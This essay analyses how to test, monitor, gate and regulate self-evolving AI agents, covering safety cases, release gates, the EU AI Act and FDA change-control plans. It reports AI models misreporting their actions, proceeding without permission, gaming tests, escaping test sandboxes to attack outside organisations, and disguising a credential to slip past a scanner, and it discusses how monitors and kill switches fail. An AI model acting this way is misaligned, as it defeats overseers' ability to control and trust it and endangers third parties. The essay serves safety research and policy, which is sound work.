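Even an ordinary new model can be less safe than the last one. In September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI could catch this because it tested the model before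 deciding whether to release it. A self-evolving agent produces successors while people are using it, and nobody decides whether to release each one unless the developer arranges for it.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer freezes one version of an agent, runs it on 3,000 tasks, and finds no safety failures. If this version fails on a fraction $p$ of such tasks, the chance of a clean result is

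$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

If an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. An agent that failed 0.1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. For any large number $n$ of clean runs, the limit at the same confidence level is roughly $3/n$.

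The calculation assumes that runs are independent draws from the same distribution, but that distribution changes once the agent rewrites its memory or tools. Even 3,000 tests at round 50 could not have revealed the refund habit that Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent learned later.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of task tested, and repeating the same few tasks adds little evidence. If the developer ran 100 tasks 30 times each, and each task always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent results and the limit would be about 3 per cent. A checker that misses failures also raises the limit. If it caught 71 per cent of failures, as the *SEABench* monitor did, 3,000 runs without a detected failure would support a limit of about 0.14 per cent.

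If the agent changes every week, testing each version for a year takes $52 \times 3{,}000 = 156{,}000$ runs. Some bad versions could still get through. A version that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so if all 52 versions were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1-0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

To reduce this to 5 per cent, the developer would need about 6,900 runs per version, or roughly 360,000 a year.

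If each run cost \$2, the original 156,000 runs would cost \$312,000, which a large company could afford. But a failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be much too high, because an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could fail ten times a day. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs per version, or 156 million runs a year at a cost of \$312 million.

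### Cheaper tests and what they assume

One way to save money needs no extra assumption. The developer can stop testing a version at its first failure, which would take only about 100 runs on average for a version that fails 1 per cent of the time. But good versions still need all 3,000 runs. The other shortcuts depend on assumptions about the agent:

| Shortcut | What it saves | What it assumes |
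|---|---|---|
| Retest only after large changes | All the runs in weeks with small changes | Small changes are harmless |
| Retest only the abilities that changed | Runs on everything else | The developer can tell which behaviour a change affects |
| Choose tasks likely to cause failures | If failures are ten times as common on them, 300 runs do the work of 3,000 | The developer knows this ratio, and it stays the same in later versions |
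| Combine results from all versions | 58 runs a week add up to 3,016 in a year | All versions have similar failure rates |
| Use simulated tasks | The cost and danger of real ones | The agent behaves the same way in real use |

Earlier experiments cast doubt on the first two assumptions. A small change was enough for a Darwin Gödel Machine agent to game its test, and the AFlow agent refused far fewer harmful requests after a change unrelated to refusals.

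Combining results across versions limits only the average failure rate. If 51 versions never fail and one fails 5 per cent of the time, the average is just under 0.1 per cent. The bad version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing its own 58 tests, and if it were then released, its users would face a risk 50 times the limit.

David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warns that a capable model may realise that a simulated task is a test and behave well for the score, then act quite differently in real use. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his argument.

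Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to occur when agents move from simulation to reality. They suggest studying this cheaply with two simulations, training agents in the less accurate one and testing them in the more accurate one. A developer of office agents could let an agent evolve in a simple mock office and then test it in a more realistic one. If the agent fails more often in the second office, it may well fail even more often in a real one. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a real office, because the agent may recognise both mock offices as tests.

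### Running the same search many times

All these tests examine particular versions of an agent, but Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment on the process that produces the versions. Researchers run an open-ended search for a fixed time, then copy its complete state and let each copy continue separately. Each copy gets a different random seed, a number that determines the program's chance choices. Because the copies share a history until then, any later differences must come from chance events after the copying. The researchers measure how large those differences become.

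The idea comes from research on evolution in living things and in software. Ecoffet and colleagues cite two early studies, from 1998 and 2004, of the role of chance in evolutionary algorithms, but say that neither considered safety or control. They propose the experiment as a way to study how predictable a search is and do not connect it to decisions about release.

A developer could make that connection by giving every copy the same safety test at the end. Suppose an agent refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, and the developer forks it into 20 copies that evolve for a month. Here are three possible results:

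| Refusal rates after a month | Average | Difference between copies |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 copies between 97% and 99% | 98% | Small |
| 18 copies at 99%, two at 60% | 95% | Large |
| All 20 copies at 80% | 80% | None |

The top row supports letting the agent evolve for a month between checks and suggests that a few copies can represent the rest.

In the middle row, the average still looks good, but a tenth of the copies have lost much of their safety. A developer who followed only one copy would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the developer released this agent at all, every copy in use would need its own checks.

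The bottom row shows a case that is predictable but unsafe. Measuring only divergence would miss this problem, so the developer also has to check how safe the copies are.

Twenty copies are a small sample, because each copy counts as one observation of the process, however many tasks it is given at the end. Even if none of the 20 went wrong, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Three hundred copies with no failures would lower that limit to about 1 per cent. A full search by the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about \$22,000, so 20 runs of that length would cost about \$440,000.

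Different seeds reproduce only some of the variety in real use, where each agent has a different user, so the copies should also get different tasks.

Nobody appears to have published a forked-run safety test of language-model agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents studies repeated some searches three or five times, but they started each search from the beginning and compared ability, not safety. *SEABench* compared evolved agents with twins that never changed, which is like a fork in which only one copy continues to evolve. In one EvoPathBench trial, reversing the order of five episodes turned a gain into a loss, which suggests that chance differences in an agent's experience could matter a great deal, at least in that simulated market.

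### A safety case for an agent that changes

A developer also needs an argument that connects the test results to the decision to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them.

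The main claim for a fixed system is that this version is safe enough for this use. For a self-evolving agent, the claim has to cover every version the agent may become, within stated limits and until a stated date. A developer would need five things to support that broader claim.

The developer's case for release should state what the agent may change and how far it may move from the last version people reviewed. For example, the agent might be allowed to add memories but not to write tools. The developer also has to show that the agent can't get around these limits.

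A developer should have test results from many evolved versions of the agent. If the safety case covers three months of use, some of the tested copies need to have accumulated about three months of changes. The developer could produce these copies by forking runs of the agent.

**Monitoring.** Real users will eventually give the agent tasks unlike those in the tests. The developer's case for release should state what proportion of known failures the monitor catches, since a lack of alarms means little if the monitor misses most of them.

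A developer could need to retest an agent after it gains a new tool or wider permissions, after an alarm, or when the approved period ends. The trigger has to measure something that changes when the agent does. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI favours basing these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss improvements in an agent's tools, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine made without changing the underlying model.

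**A developer should have proof that it can stop the agent and roll it back.** An untested stop button is weak evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since described a control that stops further output from models in its research systems within 35 seconds of a command. The control works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects don't need to build their own.

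But someone has to notice the problem before giving the command. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An agent that acted every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour and seven more in the 35 seconds. A safety case should therefore report the whole delay between a harmful action and the halt. The computing needed for monitoring matters too. OpenAI estimated that its system added 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it monitored.

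It is hard to prove that rolling back an agent has worked. Chen and colleagues point out that one success is enough to show that an attack works, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence might return. For example, before a developer deletes a false memory, the agent may have written a tool based on it. They found little evidence on repairing tools and other things derived from a bad influence, or on how agents behave when they resume changing after a repair.

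A developer could rehearse a rollback with a harmless habit, such as an odd way of signing emails. The agent would learn the habit and build on it for a month. The developer would then roll the agent back, let it start learning again, and see whether the habit returned.

Developers would need to revise a safety case of this kind regularly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that developers could keep updating a safety case throughout development and consult it after an incident. For example, if someone published a way around a model's safeguards, the response team could check whether the case had already accounted for it.

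### Harm before release

A developer who gathers this evidence only just before release may be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The company put its release deadlines ahead of their concerns. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

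The harm happened during testing, so a safety check just before release could not have prevented it. A developer needs some evidence that a model is safe before giving it tools, even if only for testing.

Chen and colleagues note that self-evolution was not what failed in July, so the incident is not evidence that agents drift. It still matters for agents that change themselves, because they need long tests, which would give any weakness in containment more time to cause trouble.

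Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares most of the more worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking. He argues that such tests don't show that the cars people buy are unsafe. This is fair for released products, which may have safeguards that the tested models lacked. But a crash test is supposed to stay inside the test hall, and the July test reached outside organisations, so the test itself needed to be safe.

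OpenAI responded by tightening security and stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. On 20 September, however, a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network's settings. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Two months of extra work had not closed every gap, which is a reason to repeat the check before training with tools as models and their surroundings change.

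### Gates from training to wide release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, alignment and controls on the wider system matter more.

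For a self-evolving agent, it makes sense to divide external deployment into limited and wide release, since every new user may create another copy that changes in its own way. The gates might then look like this:

| Gate before | What the agent could newly affect | Evidence to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training or testing with tools | Outside systems, if containment fails | Failed attempts to break containment, a tested monitor, a rehearsed stop |
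| Internal use | The company's staff, code and messages | Safety tests on many evolved copies, a rehearsed rollback |
| Limited release | A small group of outside users | A record of internal use, limits on change that hold outside the company |
| Wide release | The public | Results from the limited release over a full approval period, enough reviewers for the larger number of alarms |

OpenAI now collects some of the evidence for the first gate. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the isolation. These tests provide evidence only about models no better at escaping than the ones tested, so a more capable model needs new tests.

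Developers can easily neglect the safety check before internal use because the public can't yet use the agent. But *deployment* usually includes internal use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and employees can give an agent real tasks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development as well as before deployment for systems at its highest capability level.

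Internal use can also reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, employees observed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access.

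OpenAI sees this as support for learning through gradual deployment. Robinson criticises that approach because it fixes problems only after they appear, which he thinks makes failures inevitable. Gradual deployment seems reasonable when the likely failures are small and the company can undo them. The release gate is meant to provide evidence of both conditions before deployment.

A limited release can also miss rare failures. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 drifts into seriously harmful behaviour. A trial with 1,000 users, each with a separate agent, would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. After release to a million users, about 100 would have such an agent. Wide release therefore needs monitoring that can find rare cases, even if the trial had no failures.

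Each gate should approve a range of changes for a limited time. If an agent moved outside that range, the developer would send it back to an earlier gate, even if people had made the changes. For example, OpenAI hopes to train further models from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, and each will need its own evidence.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. 卜 describes the proposal in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

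The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, developers would fix tasks that reward cheating and track whether models detect that they are being tested. For containment, they would secure the sandboxes and the computers that host them, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. For monitoring, they would set a deadline for answering high-priority alerts, and a run would pause automatically if nobody answered in time.

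The proposal also gives people reasons to look for mistakes in the safety case. A member of another team looks for gaps in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

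After a serious incident, researchers would look for its cause by removing parts of the training or by resampling, which usually means running a model several times from the same point to see how often something happens again. Resampling resembles a short forked-run test, though OpenAI would use it to explain a past failure rather than forecast future ones. The company would then publish its conclusions.

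According to 卜, OpenAI had begun applying these guidelines and expected to keep revising them. They apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment. A developer of self-evolving agents would therefore also have to set limits on how the agents may change after training, test evolved copies, and show that it can roll them back. The plan for pausing runs when the case no longer holds would be useful at every later stage.

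### Doubts about safety cases

A well-organised argument can still rest on poor evidence. In 2024, AISI did not expect sketches of AI safety cases to justify high confidence, and wrote that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A rigorous case is even harder to make for an open-ended agent, since its developer would have to argue about behaviour that nobody has seen.

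Experts also disagree about how much effort safety cases deserve. One expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes a model that very rarely turns against people, but when it does, persuades its other copies with the argument that persuaded it. If this happened to one copy in a million, a test of 3,000 separate copies would almost certainly miss it, but with a million connected copies running, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one turned and could start to persuade the rest. The expert thinks developers will need a variety of models that don't share the same faults, and says the idea came from thinking about how to make a comprehensive safety case. A safety case that relied on such variety would need evidence that the models' faults differ.

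Another problem is that the developer writes the case and wants to release the product. The dissent report and vetoes help, but OpenAI employees would write the reports and hold the vetoes. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

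1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not cause models to do so.
3. Models have not tried to do so during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but readers may still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. METR, another of the assessors, said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

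Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for only four months, so its reports can't cover models that OpenAI trains after the team leaves.

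## What do laws and company policies require of systems that keep changing?

OpenAI let outside assessors in voluntarily. A law can require an assessment, but product-safety law usually assumes that the product people use is the same one that was assessed. For software that keeps learning after release, regulators in Europe and the United States have reached much the same solution, in which the developer describes future changes beforehand and has them checked along with the product.

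### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that an outside body must check. Before release, the provider (roughly, the company that develops and supplies the system) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

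According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with the same user. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

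Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

The new assessment may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because providers carry it out themselves in seven of the eight areas of high-risk use the Act lists. An outside body may have to take part in the eighth area, biometrics, and for many regulated products.

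Most of this does not apply yet. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the exception for learning systems. The postponement does not cover Article 43, but until the requirements apply, a provider has nothing to assess a system against.

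The postponement leaves a gap for agents that modify themselves. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Neither the amended article nor the recital explaining it mentions changes that a system makes to itself. Depending on whether those count as design changes, an agent could bring itself under the full rules or go on changing for years without anyone having to assess it.

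### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices that contain AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, set out a method for developing and testing them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the modifications in the plan without a new submission for each.

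The FDA says the method must cover how the manufacturer manages data, retrains the software, evaluates its performance and releases updates. The National Law Review notes that the guidance applies both to changes the software makes automatically and to those that need human involvement. Healthcare Dive reports that any change must also stay within the device's intended use. The FDA has already authorised plans for devices in all three of its main review routes.

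*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the December 2024 edition of the agency's guidance called for a limited number of specifically described modifications. This limit helps keep testing practical. If a plan contains ten changes that software can make in any combination, there are 1,024 possible versions, and a manufacturer might be able to test them all. With thirty changes, there are more than a billion.

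The FDA's guidance is not binding, unlike the EU exception in Article 43, but it specifies how the manufacturer should test each change, which Article 43 does not. In Europe, a learning medical device must also satisfy separate medical-device law, and Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes the relationship between the two sets of rules as unclear.

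### One agent under both sets of rules

A hypothetical hospital agent reads chest scans and moves urgent ones to the top of the radiologists' list. Its developer declares that the agent may retrain every month on new scans and may move its threshold for "urgent" anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Each new version must flag at least 95 of 100 stored scans that show a known emergency before it goes into use. The regulators accept this. The agent can also write tools for itself, and the developer has not said what those tools might do.

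| What the agent does | EU rule | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 and passes the test | No new assessment | No new submission |
| Moves the threshold to 0.60 | New assessment if the change affects compliance, for example on accuracy | Outside the plan |
| Writes a tool that reads letters from family doctors and uses them to rank scans | New assessment if the change affects compliance | Outside the plan |
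| Starts telling radiologists which patients need no follow-up | New purpose, so a new assessment | Outside the intended use |

When a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Both systems handle the first change well. The second is also manageable, because a few lines of ordinary code can stop the threshold at 0.5. The letter-reading tool is much harder to manage, because the agent could write it at night and be ranking patients with it by morning, before anyone at the company knows it exists. The company may then owe the regulator a new assessment, but it would come too late for the patients already ranked. These rules therefore protect people from an undeclared change only if a technical control stops the agent from making the change, or at least from using it before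 review.

The developer might try to avoid the problem by declaring a broader range of changes in its plan, such as letting the agent write "any tool that improves the ranking". Nobody can assess that in advance, because nobody knows what the tools will be. If the agent is open-ended for its assessors, their predictions will also keep getting worse once they stop learning about it, so a list fixed at the first assessment won't cover all the changes it later makes. Forbidding everything that isn't on the list makes the agent safer to approve, but also removes most of what made it open-ended.

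In some cases, the solution is to declare limits on the agent's effects instead of its changes. The hospital could let the agent reorder the list but never remove a scan, and have separate software send every scan to a radiologist within two hours. A new tool could then delay an urgent diagnosis by up to two hours, which is serious, but it couldn't cause a scan to go unread. Assessors can judge whether that risk is acceptable without predicting what the tool will be.

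It is uncertain whether regulators would accept this. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), changes from continued learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. That fits the idea fairly well, but the exception covers predetermined changes, and it is hard to describe a tool that nobody has imagined as predetermined. The FDA's preference for specific modifications would be an even bigger obstacle.

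### When every change is permitted

A system can also become unsafe while staying within its plan. Suppose the hospital's rule instead allowed each update to miss up to one in 200 of the emergencies that the previous version would have caught. Twelve monthly updates could all pass, yet the share of emergencies detected could fall from 95 to 89 per cent over the year. To guard against this, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification.

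CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime as a rule, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products, and warns that the backstop would add to their costs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, and such companies would benefit from a lenient reading of "substantial". But the worry about costs is reasonable for software that a company updates a few times a year. An agent that changes itself every hour makes 8,760 changes between annual checks, so it would be better to schedule its backstop by the number or effect of the changes than by the calendar.

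A permitted change to one system can also make connected systems worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of an operation, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient afterwards. The first program's provider then recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores no longer mean what they did when the other two programs were tested. The alarm program may get worse although nobody has changed it, and none of the providers has made a substantial modification.

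The same could happen with a self-modifying agent whose output goes to other agents. Each developer might show that its own agent stayed within its declared changes, but the agents together might still be unsafe.

### Agents with no declared purpose

In the cases so far, a change could be compared with a first assessment. A general-purpose office agent may never have had one, because its provider didn't offer it for a high-risk use. Under the AI Act, someone who gives such a system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that entails. This rule works when a company deliberately turns a chatbot into a tool for filtering job applications.

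An agent might take up a high-risk use that nobody deployed it for. If a user asks it to clear a backlog of email, it might find 200 job applications in the inbox and rank them, and ranking applicants is a high-risk use. CERRE concludes that the rule is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and recommends that the EU's AI Office clarify who would be responsible.

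A company that only uses an agent internally may still have these duties, since the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Testing before release is exempt unless it takes place in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, tests with real people need a registered plan, oversight by the authorities and the participants' consent.

CERRE finds it unclear whether a company that tries an updated system on some of its existing users is doing research on the new version or deploying a modified system. The same question arises when a self-modifying agent compares two versions of a tool on live users, except that the agent decides when the experiment starts. The company would need to prevent such experiments or design the agent to treat each one as a release.

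The 2026 amendments simplify enforcement for agents whose developer also made the underlying model, because the AI Office alone now supervises them, with some exceptions. It can order a company to provide access to its systems and to keep data that investigators may need. An order to preserve old versions could be especially useful when an agent keeps rewriting itself.

### Rules for the most capable models

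Other laws apply to general models because of their capability, regardless of their use. In the EU, a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The model does not need the AI Office's approval before release, but the European Commission can later have it restricted or withdrawn.

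CERRE reads the Act as normally exempting a company from the duties for general-purpose models if it uses its own model only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a service for others and don't affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption, so a company that modifies an ordinary model for its own staff could lose it if the modification made the model capable enough to pose systemic risk.

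The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers, from July 2025, comes closer to covering agents that change. Signatories promise to proceed only if they themselves judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on each model. They must update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for thinking the model safe. One of the code's examples is a model gaining access to additional tools, so signatories may have to update the report even if the model's weights stay the same. For their most capable models, signatories generally also update the report at least every six months.

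California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above \$500 million. Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each must also publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but the company itself defines in its framework what counts as substantial.

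SB 53 also covers a company's internal use of its own models. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. If the company violates its published framework, it faces a fine of up to \$1 million per violation. SB 53 does not itself forbid the release of a dangerous model, but it makes a promise in the framework not to release an unsafe model enforceable. The company can weaken that promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

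The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and largely followed California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

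These laws don't make clear how they apply to self-evolving agents. Their thresholds are based on the computing used to train a model, and California requires a new report when a model is modified. But the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting the software around a model that never changed. A developer could argue that such an agent needs no new report because it still uses the model described in the last one. The EU code's example about tools makes that argument harder to defend.

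### What prompts a company to look again

AI companies' own policies can be more specific about when to reassess a system. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing, a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in method, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for a test after each sixfold increase in effective computing and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

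Such intervals make sense when people improve a model by training it, since they know roughly how much training they have done. They are long for an agent that modifies itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment took two weeks, so it could have run several times within even the shorter interval.

OpenAI's 2025 framework depends more on judgement. It covers agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, including significant ones that the company uses only internally. It also calls for a new review if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. An agent that gave itself a powerful new tool might well meet that condition, but someone would have to notice the tool before a review could begin.

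All three companies have revised their policies since 2024. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In 2026, Anthropic moved to a policy based on regular risk reports. Both measures should help with agents that change, but neither replaces a check triggered by the agent's own modifications.

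### How OpenAI paused an internal model

In July 2026, OpenAI published a description of an unscheduled reassessment involving the long-running model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI had given a limited number of employees monitored access to the model.

During one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It described what it was doing both to the user and in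 its reasoning.

OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable when the sequence was not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This keeps false alarms from ruining long tasks, but it relies on the judgment of a user who may be eager for the result.

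Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI gives no catch rate or number of replays. It also warns that the model did not necessarily try the same thing again in a replay, so a replay without misbehaviour doesn't prove that the safeguards worked. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

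SB 53 probably would not have required a prompt report of the disguised credential. The law counts a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls as a reportable incident only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Here the model had openly explained its actions to the user, and the developer is the first to judge how much the risk has grown.

OpenAI's account does not suggest that the model was modifying itself. The tests missed its failures simply because the model worked for longer than the tests ran. An agent that also changed its own tools while it worked would need at least as much monitoring, and anyone pausing it would have to preserve the version that caused the problem.

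Pausing also came too late to keep other benchmark participants from seeing the method in the public submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but six later record-setting entries cite the method.

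## Must safety come before deployment?

Most current rules would let a company release an open-ended agent without first showing regulators that it is safe. Sheth and colleagues think that safety should come first. This could mean that developers must solve the safety problems before they build more capable open-ended agents, or only before large numbers of people use them. It could also mean just that safety research must keep up with what the agents can do.

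### Before what?

Two hypothetical projects show why it matters whether safety must come before deployment. A university group wants to run a more capable self-modifying agent in a well-isolated sandbox. A company wants to give a million people a self-modifying assistant but has never tested how it behaves after a month of modifying itself.

| Demand | University experiment | Company release |
|---|---|---|
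| Safety before further development | Must wait | Must wait |
| Safety before large-scale deployment | May go ahead | Must wait |
| Safety research alongside capability | May go ahead if safety research keeps up | May go ahead if safety research keeps up |

The demand in the bottom row is easy to accept because it doesn't name a point at which a developer has to stop.

The position paper's demands have changed between versions. In the 2025 workshop version, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues asked researchers to address the risks "for a safe and responsible deployment". The 2026 title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, makes the order explicit. In the new abstract, Sheth and colleagues write that the challenges "must be addressed preemptively", but ask only that people examine the risks before large-scale deployment.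 A developer could meet that request by examining a risk thoroughly, then release the agent without having found a solution.

Sheth and colleagues' position statement goes further than the title and asks for safety before "further development". Yet in their reply to critics, they deny that they want to constrain development broadly. ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the research institute of co-author Sahar Abdelnabi, describes the core message most mildly. Its *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026) states that safety research "must advance alongside capabilities".

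The demand about large-scale deployment best fits the title and the reply to critics, and it also fits the requests in the 2025 version. In that version, Sheth and colleagues ask funding bodies to pay for safety mechanisms and evaluations, and to press researchers to consider the risks of their work. They want researchers on open-endedness to treat safety as central to their field, and safety researchers to study the particular risks of open-ended systems. They ask policymakers to require audits of "sufficiently capable" systems, and they ask companies that deploy such systems to test their oversight and guardrails rigorously and to assess catastrophic risks with outside groups. They also want the public to have a say, because only a few companies have the resources to run these systems.

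None of these requests would make anyone stop development. Policymakers could use the audits to control releases, but they would first have to decide which systems need an audit and whether failing it blocks a release.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the 2026 paper. The best objections come from work on other questions and from the opposing views that Sheth and colleagues themselves list.

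### The case for waiting

The simplest reason to put safety first is that some harm is permanent. Once an agent has posted medical records online, for example, nobody can make them private again. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that keeps making scientific discoveries and eventually produces the recipe for a dangerous new virus. That result would be hard to foresee when the search began, and nobody could withdraw the recipe once it had spread.

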